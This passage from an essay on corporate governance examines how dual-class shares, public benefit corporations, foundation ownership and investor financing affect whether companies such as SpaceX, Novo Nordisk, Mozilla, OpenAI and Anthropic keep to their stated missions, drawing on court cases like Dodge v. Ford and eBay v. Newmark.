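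The bylaws restrict other suits as well. Shareholders must bring almost any dispute with SpaceX or its directors to the Texas Business Court, without a jury, and cannot bring a class action unless the company agrees. If a court refuses to send a case there, the dispute goes to private arbitration in Houston. If more than three similar claims reach arbitration within three years, the others must wait until the first is over. A person who has lost $2,000 can't afford to sue alone, so without class actions many small investors will have no practical way to recover their losses.

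Hart and Zingales's remedy is hard to use too. SpaceX told investors that shareholders can put a proposal to a vote only if they own 3% of the voting shares for six months and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. They would then still need to persuade Musk to support the proposal.

### What investors said, and what they did

Three officials responsible for public pension funds complained to SpaceX about its governance before the company published its terms. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026) wrote *Letter to SpaceX re* on behalf of the funds of New York City, New York State and California's public employees, which together manage more than $1 trillion. Bloomberg (2026) reported that the officials objected to an "extreme governance structure" and that, according to Levine, they never got a reply.

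The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) followed on June 9, three days before trading began. The council represents pension funds, endowments and other large investors, and 13 state financial officers backed its letter, as the Comptroller of Maryland's *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers* (2026) records. It asked SpaceX for one vote per share or, failing that, a date on which the extra votes would end. It also wanted a mostly independent board, an independent review of deals with Musk's other companies, and access to the courts. (The letter says Musk's votes would rise to 88.4% after the sale, but SpaceX's own table has them falling to 84.4%.)

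The council also objected to how early SpaceX let some insiders sell their shares. Investors have a strong claim against a company for false statements in the registration documents for its shares, but only if they can trace their shares to those documents. Buyers can hardly ever do so once insiders start selling older shares. Companies usually make insiders wait 180 days, but SpaceX let some sell after about two months, which shortened the period in which new buyers would have this protection.

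SpaceX argued in its prospectus that a single court would apply Texas law more consistently, and that its takeover defences would push bidders to negotiate with the board and perhaps offer more. Both arguments are common, and the one about takeovers has some force, but neither is a reason to let the founder block his own dismissal. SpaceX also said that Musk's large stake gave him a reason to help the company succeed, but it warned that he was free to sell it.

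The complaints did not hurt demand. By the time the council wrote, investors had already asked for more shares than SpaceX was selling. Bloomberg reported that governance was a dealbreaker for some funds, including Denmark's AkademikerPension. The council had conceded that founder-led companies can create a lot of value and that SpaceX would have no trouble raising money.

As at Snap, the buyers knew the terms and wanted the shares anyway. But investors who dislike the terms may still buy if the price is low enough, and one investor's refusal changes nothing if others buy instead. Index funds have even less choice, since they buy whatever is in their index. High demand shows that investors thought SpaceX was worth $135 a share with Musk in control, but not whether they would have paid more if he had been easier to remove.

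### Texas and Delaware compete for companies

SpaceX could adopt many of these terms because Texas had just changed its law. The company moved there from Delaware in February 2024, weeks after Chancellor McCormick cancelled Musk's Tesla award. In 2025 Texas allowed listed companies to set the 3% ownership minimum for derivative suits and to restrict shareholder proposals. It also wrote a strong version of the business judgment rule into statute, so a shareholder who sues a director must now prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. A federal court has upheld another Texas company's minimum for derivative suits.

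Delaware, which risked losing more companies, adopted its one-third threshold for controllers the same year. The law also made controllers' deals easier to defend. Courts had protected such a deal under the business judgment rule only if both an independent committee and the other shareholders approved it. Most deals now need just one of those approvals.

Supporters of these laws argue that people with tiny stakes, and their lawyers, were bringing suits that cost companies more than they were worth, and some probably were. Bebchuk and Kastiel told The Voice of Corporate Governance that the Delaware law substantially weakened the limits on controllers. They count more than 900 American public companies with a controller, most of them incorporated in Delaware, so the change there affects far more shareholders than the one in Texas. It also came at a bad time for those shareholders, who rely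 on the courts because they can't win a vote.

### Ending the extra votes

A sunset clause would give shareholders their votes back without banning dual-class shares. It converts the founder's high-vote shares into ordinary ones. The trigger can be a date, an event such as the founder's departure, or the size of the founder's stake.

| Type of clause | Example | Problem it addresses | How a founder might respond |
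|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based | Seven years after listing | A founder's advantage fades | Rush projects to finish before the date |
| Event-based | Founder dies or stops being chief executive | Heirs or absent founders keep control | Stay in the job too long |
| Ownership-based | Founder's equity falls below 10% | A small stake weakens incentives | Avoid selling shares or issuing new ones |

The Council of Institutional Investors prefers a limit of seven years, which shareholders could extend if each class voted to do so. It asked American stock exchanges in 2018 to require such limits, and Bebchuk and Kastiel note that the investment manager BlackRock also supports them. Seven years is somewhat arbitrary. Google's limit would have expired in 2011, when Android was already succeeding, but a rocket company might have little to show after seven years. The option to extend helps because investors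 know much more about a founder by then than they did at the listing, though they still may not be able to judge a half-finished project.

An event-based clause, which ends a founder's extra votes when the founder dies or leaves the company, is the easiest kind for believers in founders to accept, because a founder's heirs may not share the founder's vision. Such a clause would stop Snap's founders from keeping those votes if they left. But it leaves the votes with a founder who stays and performs badly, and gives that founder another reason to stay.

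Bebchuk and Kastiel also propose ownership-based clauses, which end a founder's extra votes when the founder's stake falls below a set percentage. These directly address the problem of founders keeping control with small stakes. At SpaceX, a 10% minimum would let Musk sell about three quarters of the shares he owns outright before he lost his extra votes. But a founder's percentage also falls when the company issues shares to raise money, so a founder close to the limit might turn down money that the company needs, or have it borrow too much instead.

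SpaceX put no time limit on its extra votes. Once a company has listed on such terms, other shareholders can't add a sunset clause without the founder's agreement, so investors have to insist on one before the listing or persuade exchanges or lawmakers to require one.

A sunset clause also wouldn't protect the mission. If Musk's extra votes ended in 2033, shareholders could elect a board that cancelled the Mars programme and paid the money out to them. A founder who wants to settle Mars would therefore refuse the clause, but so would one who just wants to stay in charge, and investors can't tell the two apart.

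## The case for writing the purpose into the company's legal form

A founder can lose interest in a mission and shareholders can vote it down, so some reformers want to put the purpose into the company's legal form, where it would bind both. A more practical reason is that directors of an ordinary American company who openly put the public ahead of shareholders may lose in court, as the controlling owners of Ford and craigslist did.

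### Henry Ford and the Dodge brothers

By 1916 Henry Ford owned 58% of the Ford Motor Company and effectively chose its directors, while the brothers John and Horace Dodge owned 10%. The company had made about $60 million in the past year and held nearly $54 million in cash and bonds. Ford stopped the special dividends that shareholders had come to expect, cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, and planned to double the factory and build an iron smelter. He said he wanted to employ more people and spread the benefits of his industrial system. The Dodges sued, asking the courts to order a dividend and stop the expansion.

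The Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919) put the cost of Ford Motor's price cut at $48 million or more a year. The judges gathered from Henry Ford's testimony that he thought the company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public. In the best-known passage of the opinion, they wrote that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose how to pursue that end but may not change it. They upheld an order requiring the company to pay a special dividend of about $19.3 million.

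Ford won the rest of the case. The court let the expansion go ahead and left prices, wages and working hours to the directors, remarking that "judges are not business experts". It ordered the dividend because the company could have paid for all its plans at once and still had nearly $30 million left.

Rhee (2023) calls the famous sentence about profit gratuitous. Ford also had commercial reasons for his plans. The company had a very profitable monopoly and needed a lot of cash for its huge River Rouge factory (Roe, 2021). Any profit-seeking owner might cut prices to sell more cars, or hold back dividends to build a factory. If Ford had defended his plans in those terms, the Dodges would have had a weaker case. According to ProMarket, he ended the dispute in 1919 by buying their shares for $25 million, and the ruling does not bind courts outside Michigan.

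### craigslist and eBay

Delaware's best-known case on the question concerned craigslist, a classified advertising website with about 34 employees. Nearly all its advertisements were free, and it charged only for job postings in some cities and apartment listings in New York. Craig Newmark, the founder, and James Buckmaster, the chief executive, together owned 71.6%. The auction company eBay had bought the other 28.4% in 2004 for $32 million, half of which went to Newmark and Buckmaster.

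In 2007 eBay launched a rival site in the United States, as its contract with craigslist allowed. Newmark and Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its stake, and when it refused, they used their control of the board to do three things:

- They adopted a "poison pill", a plan that restricted eBay from buying more shares and stopped it from selling its whole stake to one buyer.
- They offered new shares to any shareholder who gave craigslist the first chance to buy their existing ones. They accepted the offer themselves and eBay declined, which cut its stake to 24.9%.
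- They staggered the directors' terms, so that eBay could no longer elect a director on its own.

Newmark and Buckmaster said the poison pill would protect craigslist's community service after they died, when their heirs might sell to a company like eBay. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, Chandler (2010) cancelled the pill and the new shares but allowed the staggered terms. He found that the two men had really adopted the pill to punish eBay for competing. He admired their wish to serve communities, but held that directors of a for-profit company could not use a poison pill to defend a policy of not maximising its value for shareholders. He reasoned that the two men had chosen that legal form and taken millions from eBay, so they were bound by the duties to shareholders that came with it.

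Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for more advertisements, and eBay had not asked him to. He accepted that directors can give to charity, pay higher wages or promote a particular culture if they rationally judge that shareholders will benefit in the end. Newmark and Buckmaster could therefore keep the advertisements free for as long as they held a majority. They lost when they tried to bind whoever came after them, which a mission needs if it is to outlast its founders. (craigslist bought back eBay's shares in 2015.)

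Both cases reward directors for describing generosity as good business, even though craigslist's users would see the same website whatever reason its board gave.

Directors have even less discretion when they sell control of a company. Under Delaware's *Revlon* decision of 1986, the board of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available for shareholders. It cannot accept a lower bid on the grounds that the bidder would treat users or employees better. In a cash sale, it also cannot argue that shareholders will gain in the long run, because the sale ends their interest in the company.

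### What a public benefit corporation must do

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013 to give directors more freedom. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the charter must name at least one specific public benefit, which can be almost any good effect on people other than shareholders, including an artistic, medical or scientific one. Directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. OpenAI's business, which has a nonprofit parent, and Anthropic, where a trust elects directors, both use the public benefit corporation form.

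The statute does not specify how directors should weigh these interests. Suppose Larkspur becomes a PBC whose stated benefit is access to medical care for people who do not share a language with their doctor. Its board is again considering whether to sell recordings of patients for $10 million. The sale would help shareholders and harm the patients in the recordings. It might also serve the stated benefit if Larkspur spent the money on adding languages. Directors could reasonably disagree about whether to sell.

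The law protects directors whichever way they decide. A director meets the balancing duty if the decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself create a conflict. Neither the stated benefit nor any harm to the patients gives directors a duty to them, so the patients cannot sue for a failure to balance.

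Shareholders can sue only if, alone or together, they hold at least 2% of the shares in a private company, or 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less, in a listed one. If Larkspur were private and worth $500 million, its shareholders would need $10 million of shares, but after a listing at the same value they would need only $2 million. At a listed company worth $100 billion, $2 million is 0.002% of the shares, which is far easier to reach than SpaceX's 3% threshold. Even so, only shareholders can enforce a duty that exists partly to protect other people from shareholders' demands. Some will share the mission, as Hart and Zingales would expect, but a shareholder who wants more profit can bring the same kind of suit.

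A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years. The board sets the objectives, chooses the standards for measuring progress, and assesses whether the company has met them. The law does not require the company to publish the report or to have an outsider check it.

### Easier to enter, easier to leave

The form was originally hard to adopt or abandon. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 47* (2013) required large majorities of every class of shares, including shares that normally had no vote. A later amendment lowered the vote needed to adopt the form to two-thirds, and the Assembly's *House Bill No. 341* (2020) lowered the vote needed to adopt or abandon it to a simple majority.

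| | 2013 act | Since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote to become a PBC | 90% of each class | Majority |
| Vote to stop being a PBC | Two-thirds of each class | Majority |
| Special right for shareholders who oppose entry to have a court value their shares and be paid for them | Yes | No |

A listed company could hardly ever have won 90% of each class of shares, since many shareholders do not vote. The lower vote required for exit may also have helped the form spread, because investors are more willing to enter an arrangement they can leave.

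However, the change to the 2013 rule weakened the protection against a controlling founder. Larkspur's founders have 61% of the votes after its listing. Under the 2013 rule, they would also have needed the support of two-thirds of the ordinary shares to give up PBC status. Now they and the board they elect can do it without any outside votes, unless the charter requires more. The change also helps investors who hold a majority before a listing and want to drop the mission.

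### Permission without compulsion

According to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026), no court ruled directly on the duties of directors of public benefit corporations (PBCs) until July 2026. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. Its debt terms required it to hold $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025. Two of its lenders, which already owned about 25% of the shares, offered $20 million. In return, they wanted to convert nearly $109 million of existing debt into shares, eventually at $2.25 each. MPower's previous funding round, in 2021, had valued the shares at $15.50 each.

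The conversion would give the lenders nearly 85% of the company. Holders of more than half the shares objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one. Shareholders who together owned nearly 30% then sued.

Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, dismissed the case. He held that directors of a public benefit corporation who sell control do not have to pursue the best price alone, because that would contradict their duty to balance shareholders' interests against other interests. He left open whether courts should still check that such a sale is reasonable. Neither answer would have helped these shareholders, who accepted that the committee was independent and complained only that it had not searched hard enough for a better deal. Their complaint did not mention the other interests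 that the committee had to balance. They later argued that the committee had done no balancing at all, but Cook held that they had to support that claim with facts, and that the committee did not have to disprove it.

Suppose that MPower's committee had two acceptable offers, one with a higher price and one with better terms for students. It could safely take either if the directors were informed and independent and MPower got something of value in return. Taking the second would give up some of the shareholders' money, which the board of an ordinary Delaware company could not safely do in a sale of control. The duty therefore permits a sacrifice of profit much more clearly than it requires one.

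Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, say the protection works like a business judgment rule written into statute. They advise boards to record in their minutes that they considered each of the three interests. This is sensible legal advice, but a board that cares little about students can follow it as easily as one that cares a lot.

Directors who fail to balance the competing interests will rarely have to pay damages. Most charters excuse directors from damages unless they acted disloyally or in bad faith. For this purpose, a PBC director's failure to balance does not by itself count as either, unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise.

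A company that wants a stronger commitment can write one into its charter. The charter can treat directors' failure to balance the three interests as a breach of their duty of loyalty, and it can require annual public reports, outside certification and a larger shareholder vote to give up PBC status. These terms are better evidence of commitment than PBC status alone, because they are optional. But shareholders still elect the directors, and directors chosen for their interest in profit will probably give profit more weight.

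### Companies that belong to foundations

Foundation ownership changes who elects the directors. An industrial foundation, also called an enterprise foundation, is a nonprofit that controls a business. It has no owners, its charter sets out its purpose, and its board usually chooses its own successors. A founder who gives shares to the foundation normally cannot take them back, and heirs cannot sell them. The form is most common in northern Europe, especially Denmark.

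The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The foundation has about 28% of the equity but 77% of the votes, because most of its shares carry ten times as many votes as the listed ones.

A charitable foundation owns about 94% of the equity in Bosch, the German engineering company, but has no votes. A separate trust, whose members include current and former Bosch executives, has about 93% of the votes and almost no equity. The foundation therefore cannot press Bosch for larger dividends, and the trust's members gain almost nothing personally from paying them.

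The physicist Ernst Abbe set up the Carl Zeiss Foundation in 1889. It still owns all of the optics company Zeiss and the glassmaker Schott, and its statute forbids it from selling them. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, report that the foundation uses its income to meet the business's capital needs, share surpluses with employees, and support research and community projects.

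Economists have traditionally expected companies owned by foundations to do badly. Even a controlling founder with a small stake bears part of any loss, but a foundation's board members bear none. They cannot lose their seats in a takeover, and their pay does not depend on profit. Supporters reply that the same arrangement makes the company's promises more believable. For instance, employees may work harder to learn skills that are useful only at that company if they trust its owner not to sell it or cut jobs for a quick gain.

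### Do foundation-owned companies last longer and earn more?

The evidence mostly favours the supporters. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish companies owned by foundations with Danish companies that had other owners. The foundations kept their companies longer than other controlling shareholders did. The foundation-owned companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less, survived longer and scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment.

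In Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* (2015), Steen Thomsen, who led the research, said that foundation-owned companies live five times as long as "other types of companies". That comparison group includes many small companies that close within a few years. A founder can only give a company to a foundation if it has lasted long enough to be worth giving. Foundation-owned companies have therefore already passed the stage at which most failures happen, and would probably outlive the average company under any owner. They also replace managers less often, but this may mean that the owner is patient with good managers or too tolerant of bad ones.

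Schröder and Thomsen used closer comparisons to study financial returns. They looked for listed companies worldwide in which a foundation was the largest owner and had at least 20% of the votes. After excluding banks, other financial companies and utilities, they had enough data on 97 companies. They matched these by industry and size with companies owned by families or investors, and followed all of them from 2001 to 2020.

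The foundation-owned companies had higher earnings and market values relative to their assets. Share prices also reacted more favorably when they announced acquisitions, which is a useful test of whether managers without a demanding owner waste money. The advantage was greater in industries such as life sciences, where outsiders find it hard to judge quality.

Schröder and Thomsen do not conclude that foundation ownership is better. Founders choose it for reasons that researchers cannot easily measure, such as the company's culture, and those reasons may also affect profits. Companies also rarely move into or out of foundation ownership, so researchers have few chances to compare the same company before and after. The paper discloses that several foundations that own companies paid for the research and that the Novo Nordisk Foundation supported Thomsen. The results are still worth taking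 seriously, but this funding is a reason to want other researchers to repeat them. The safest conclusion is that foundation ownership does not usually ruin a company's finances, as the traditional theory predicted it might.

These studies provide less evidence about missions. Thomsen and colleagues describe preserving the company as an industrial foundation's most important goal, so a company's long life shows that its foundation achieved that goal, but not that anyone outside the company benefited. Some foundations also exist to distribute profits to the founder's family. In more relevant earlier work, Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies scored higher on environmental and social measures. But a high score on these general measures does not show that a company kept to its own purpose.

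### Novo Nordisk replaces its board

*Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of research from Europe and the United States, warns that foundation ownership works only with good governance, which is not guaranteed. Novo Nordisk faced this problem in 2025. Its share price had fallen by more than half since mid-2024, as its American rival Eli Lilly took much of the market for weight-loss drugs. The company announced in May that its chief executive would leave, and in September that it would cut about 9,000 jobs.

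The foundation then demanded a broad change of directors. The board offered to add new members but wanted some continuity. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors announced that they would leave because they could not agree with the foundation. In November shareholders elected a new board, with Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair. Sørensen, who already chaired the foundation and had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive until 2016, said the old board had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market.

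The foundation removed directors it thought were failing, probably faster than scattered shareholders could have, so it was not the passive owner that critics of the form expect. But because it acted over commercial performance, the episode is poor evidence on whether it would dismiss a board that made plenty of money while neglecting patients.

The foundation had as much power as a controlling founder, so other investors could not have stopped the change. The same person now led both the company and the foundation that was supposed to supervise it. If the foundation had misjudged the situation, neither the other shareholders nor the patients who depend on the company's drugs could have replaced the foundation's board.

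### Mozilla and its largest customer

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, seems to have solved nearly all of these problems. The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation owns the whole company, so there are no outside shareholders like the Dodge brothers or eBay to demand higher profits. The foundation's stated mission is to keep the internet open and accessible to all.

Most of Mozilla's money, however, comes from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine. In 2025 Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified that Firefox brought in about 90% of the company's revenue and that about 85% of this came from the deal with Google. By these figures, Google supplied roughly three quarters of Mozilla's revenue. Google also makes Chrome, the browser that took much of Firefox's market, and earns most of its money from advertising, while Mozilla campaigns for online privacy.

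Google's payments have not given it complete control over Mozilla, which has sometimes acted against Google's interests. Mozilla made Yahoo the default search engine for American users in 2014, before returning to Google three years later. In 2019 it began blocking many of the cookies that advertisers use to follow people between websites, and Google kept paying.

The dependence mattered more when the American government tried to weaken Google's search monopoly by proposing, among other measures, to ban Google from paying browsers for this position. Muhlheim testified that the ban could put Firefox out of business, so Mozilla, which exists to keep the internet open, was opposing a measure meant to open up the search market. Mozilla had a serious argument, since losing Firefox would leave people with fewer independent browsers. But it would have found the ban much easier to support if it had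 earned its money elsewhere. In September 2025 the judge allowed the payments to continue but banned exclusive deals.

Google can put most of Mozilla's revenue at risk by declining to renew a contract, even though it has no shares in Mozilla, no votes and no seats on its board. The foundation owns all of the company, but that ownership doesn't let it prevent this.

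## The case that the need for capital defeats any internal structure

Sceptics of internal structures think any company with large bills will end up depending on someone else's money as much as Mozilla does. A trust or a founder may have every vote, but the people who supply money, computing power or scarce skills can leave, and most of them want the company to make a profit.

### From hostile bidders to suppliers and staff

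Hart and Zingales attribute "amoral drift" to pressure from bidders for a company's shares. A board that fears a bid may drop its scruples before one arrives. The law professor Roberto Tallarita applied this idea to AI companies after OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board took him back within days, when he and key staff seemed likely to leave for Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Tallarita's *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) drew lessons from the episode for other companies with dangerous products. Board Agenda (2023) reported his conclusion that good corporate governance can help for a while, but only governments can control catastrophic risks in the long run.

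*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues more specifically that although OpenAI and Anthropic had shielded their boards from shareholders, the main threat came from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who have a claim on future profits and can cripple the company by leaving. The chapter predicts that both companies will drift towards profit for this reason. Its main evidence is the same few days at OpenAI, and it admits that its account of why the board gave way is speculation.

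*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, compares three companies with different legal forms. Google, which owns the AI laboratory DeepMind, is an ordinary for-profit company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, added a business with capped profits, and later turned that business into a public benefit corporation. Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with a trust. All three say they want to benefit humanity, but Lévesque concludes that they put money first when it conflicts with that aim. Lévesque attributes this to the rising cost of training and running AI systems. Anthropic, for example, had raised more than $30 billion by September 2025, and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

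### How a liquidation preference changes an investor's choice

Financing can steer a company long before anyone threatens to leave. Suppose an investor pays Larkspur $100 million for preferred stock equal to 20% of its shares. The stock carries a simple liquidation preference. If someone buys Larkspur, the investor can either take the first $100 million or convert to ordinary shares and take 20% of the price. For a price of *S* million dollars, conversion pays when

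0.2 × *S* > 100

and so when *S* is above 500. At any price between $100 million and $500 million the investor receives the same $100 million, and has no financial reason to hold out for a better offer. Every extra dollar in that range would go to the founders, employees and other ordinary shareholders.

Suppose Larkspur has a firm offer of $150 million. It could refuse the offer and spend everything it has on a new product, which would give the company a 30% chance of becoming worth $1 billion and a 70% chance of becoming worth nothing.

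| | Investor | Ordinary shareholders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | $100 million | $50 million | $150 million |
| Gamble and succeed | $200 million | $800 million | $1 billion |
| Gamble and fail | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Average result of the gamble | $60 million | $240 million | $300 million |

On average, the gamble is worth twice as much as the sale, but the investor would receive $40 million less from it and ordinary shareholders would receive $190 million more, so the ordinary shareholders want to continue. Goshen and Hamdani's founders and investors disagreed because they saw different odds, whereas here both sides accept the same odds and disagree because they own different kinds of share. If the investor held ordinary shares, it would receive only $30 million from the sale and would want the gamble too.

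Ordinary shareholders, like the investor, may prefer the option that is worth less overall. The gamble is worth more overall than the sale if its chance of success is above 15%, but the investor wants to gamble only if the chance is above 50%, while ordinary shareholders want to gamble whenever it is above 6.25%. At a 10% chance, ordinary shareholders would refuse a $150 million offer and take a gamble worth $100 million on average, because the investor would bear most of the loss.

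None of these figures measures the effect on the patients who use Larkspur. The buyer might drop the less common languages, and a failed gamble would end the service. An investor with control could choose the sale or the gamble without caring about patients.

### Why a venture fund may still want the gamble

A venture fund usually owns stakes in many companies and expects several to fail, so it depends on a few very large wins. Getting only its money back from Larkspur would do little for its results.

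A hypothetical fund put $100 million into each of ten companies. Its partners believe that their clients will not invest in their next fund unless this one returns at least $2 billion. Nine of the companies have returned a total of $1.85 billion. Selling the tenth, Larkspur, would raise that to $1.95 billion, while a successful gamble would raise it to $2.05 billion. The partners may prefer a 30% chance of reaching the target to the certainty of missing it, even though gambling would leave their clients $40 million worse off on average than selling.

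A large enough payoff makes the gamble attractive even without such a target. If Larkspur had a 10% chance of becoming worth $10 billion, the investor's 20% would be worth $200 million on average, twice what the investor would get from the sale.

A liquidation preference can therefore make an investor want to sell early, while the need for very large wins can make the same investor want to take more risk. Neither incentive favours a company that grows slowly and makes a modest profit. Venture investors call such companies "the living dead", because they take up a partner's time with little prospect of a lucrative exit. A company that serves patients well at a small profit could easily be one of them. In one study, 20% of investments ended up this way, and in more than three quarters of those cases the investors tried to sell the company or merge it.

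### What the Trados directors owed ordinary shareholders

Trados, a real company that also made translation software, had this problem. It was founded in 1984 and began raising venture capital in 2000. Its revenue grew from $13.9 million in 2000 to $24.8 million in 2003, but it was still losing money. In 2003, a board member from the venture firm Sequoia told his partners that, at best, they could expect to get their capital back. He later testified that his time was his scarcest resource and that he would rather spend it on a new company that might become the next Google.

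Laster (2013), in *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation*, describes how Trados's board dismissed the chief executive in 2004 and began looking for a buyer. The board also promised managers a bonus if they achieved a sale, even one that left ordinary shareholders with nothing. In 2005 a competitor, SDL, bought Trados for $60 million. The managers received the first $7.8 million and the preferred shareholders received the other $52.2 million, which was less than their full preference of $57.9 million. Ordinary shareholders received nothing, but would have received $2.1 million without the bonus.

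The bonus mattered because managers often hold ordinary shares and might otherwise oppose such a sale. The new chief executive received $2.34 million, at least 23% of his personal wealth, and a founder still on the board received about $1.1 million. In the Larkspur example, an investor who gains $40 million from an early sale could similarly afford to pay the founders to support it.

An ordinary shareholder sued, arguing that the board should have kept Trados independent. Laster held that directors must try to maximise the company's long-term value for its ordinary shareholders, who own whatever remains after the company has met its contracts. The company must honour a liquidation preference because it is a contractual right, but directors have no duty to arrange a sale to benefit its holders. Six of the seven directors had conflicts of interest or lacked independence, so the defendants had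 to prove that the deal was fair.

The Trados directors had not followed a fair process, but they still won the case. Vice Chancellor Laster found that the ordinary shares had been worth nothing before the sale, so their owners had lost nothing. Unpaid dividends of 8% a year kept adding to the liquidation preference, so Trados had to keep gaining value just to stop its ordinary shareholders from falling further behind.

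The case is good evidence of how investors with board seats may treat a moderately successful company. It does not show that capital defeats a mission structure, because Trados had none. The duty Laster described protects only the ordinary shareholders' money, so it would not help a founder who objected because a buyer would abandon the company's purpose.

### Pressure without votes

Investors don't need board seats to influence a company that is about to run out of cash. Suppose Larkspur has $60 million left and spends $10 million a month, and its investors refuse to fund the next round unless it sells its recordings of patients. Even if a charity elects most of the directors, the board has six months to find other money, cut spending or give in. When MPower was short of cash, its board handed control to two of the company's lenders, even though it was a public benefit corporation.

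One investor's refusal has little effect if others are eager to invest. Ewens and Malenko found that founders kept more control of their boards when capital became more plentiful. SpaceX's listing is a serious problem for the claim that companies must eventually accept investors' terms, because investors accepted the founder's terms. Sceptics can reply that buyers expected SpaceX's other businesses to make money, and that a company whose mission consumed all its profits would attract far fewer buyers. But investors' power depends on how many other sources of funding a company has, as well as on how much money it needs.

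Suppliers can be even harder to replace. Observers believe much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI came as credits for Microsoft's cloud computing service, and Altman once said losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. Anthropic also buys computing power from some of its shareholders. A supplier that expects only cash wants a stable customer that can pay its bills. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that owning shares makes a supplier more willing to accept risk, because the supplier also profits if the customer grows very large.

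Shares have a similar effect on staff. Employees who receive only a salary have reason to prefer a stable company, but startups are usually short of cash and pay partly in shares. A sale of employees' shares in early 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. (The chapter describes this as an increase of nearly 300%, but it is 176%.) When the board dismissed Altman, outside investors began to withdraw from deals to buy employees' shares, so the staff who threatened to resign had a lot of money at stake. They could also risk making the threat because other companies wanted to hire them.

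The OpenAI employees who threatened to quit may have trusted Altman or thought the board had behaved badly, so their threat doesn't prove that money was their motive. Employees who care about a mission can also leave when they think their company is neglecting it, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

### Do all structures lead to the same conduct?

*Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), a summary published two weeks before the full report, makes two claims. The first is that structure alone does not force AI companies to keep to their missions. The evidence for this is strong, since even public benefit corporation law leaves directors free to choose profit. The second is that structures meant to balance profit and responsibility "cannot withstand financial pressure". This is much harder to establish, and a few clear exceptions would refute it.

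To be a convincing exception, a company would have to give up money that an ordinary rival in its position would take. The loss would have to be real, not just an investment in its reputation. The company's structure would also need to have made the decision possible or stopped someone from reversing it.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has some of these features. According to Platformer, Anthropic refused to let its AI be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. A company that always put sales first would probably have agreed. However, the refusal may have helped Anthropic attract other customers and staff. It was also narrow, since the Pentagon relied heavily on Anthropic's technology during its war on Iran (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*). And the founders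 of an ordinary company could also have refused, so the dispute is weak evidence of the effect of Anthropic's structure.

OpenAI provides better evidence that structure can matter. In May 2025, after outside pressure, its nonprofit dropped a plan to give up control of the business (Future of Life Institute, 2026). An ordinary company would have had no controlling nonprofit for outsiders to defend. But the result may not last. An expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the state attorneys general to change their October 2025 agreement with the company if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation.

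Some critics have the opposite worry. Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that OpenAI and Anthropic take billions of dollars from investors and then let self-appointed people decide how much profit to sacrifice. If structure never had any effect, investors would have nothing to fear from these people. But Fried and Reiter are describing a risk, and the people who hold this power may never use it.

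Even if the three companies behaved identically, that would not prove their structures had no effect. A trust's power to replace directors might matter only in a crisis, so two companies would look alike for years before it made a difference. A company with a mission might also adopt a safety practice that its rivals then copied, in which case their conduct would become more similar because the structure had worked.

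Lévesque blames the need to raise capital, but Google can pay for DeepMind out of its own profits. If Google behaves like OpenAI and Anthropic, the need for outside capital cannot be the whole explanation. Competition for customers, or a desire for profit, might lead all three companies to make the same choices even if none of them needed to raise money.

A more modest view fits the evidence better. Gadinis (2026), in teaching material on AI and company law, says that internal structures give discretion to people committed to the mission but do not dictate how they use it. On this view, financial pressure means those people must give up more to choose the mission, and the outcome depends on how much they are willing to give up.

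### What the sceptics would do instead

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests changing how companies pay the people they depend on. Employees could receive more shares if the company met safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. But someone would have to measure safety, and if the board did so, the scheme would fail once the board had drifted. Such awards usually pay out after three years, and some harms might take much longer to appear.

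A company could also borrow money and pay staff and suppliers in cash. The chapter discusses bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Both would make drifting from the mission expensive for existing shareholders. But few lenders want to accept low returns for someone else's mission. OpenAI has said that donations and capped profits could not cover its costs, so a company with costs that large would probably struggle to find enough such lenders.

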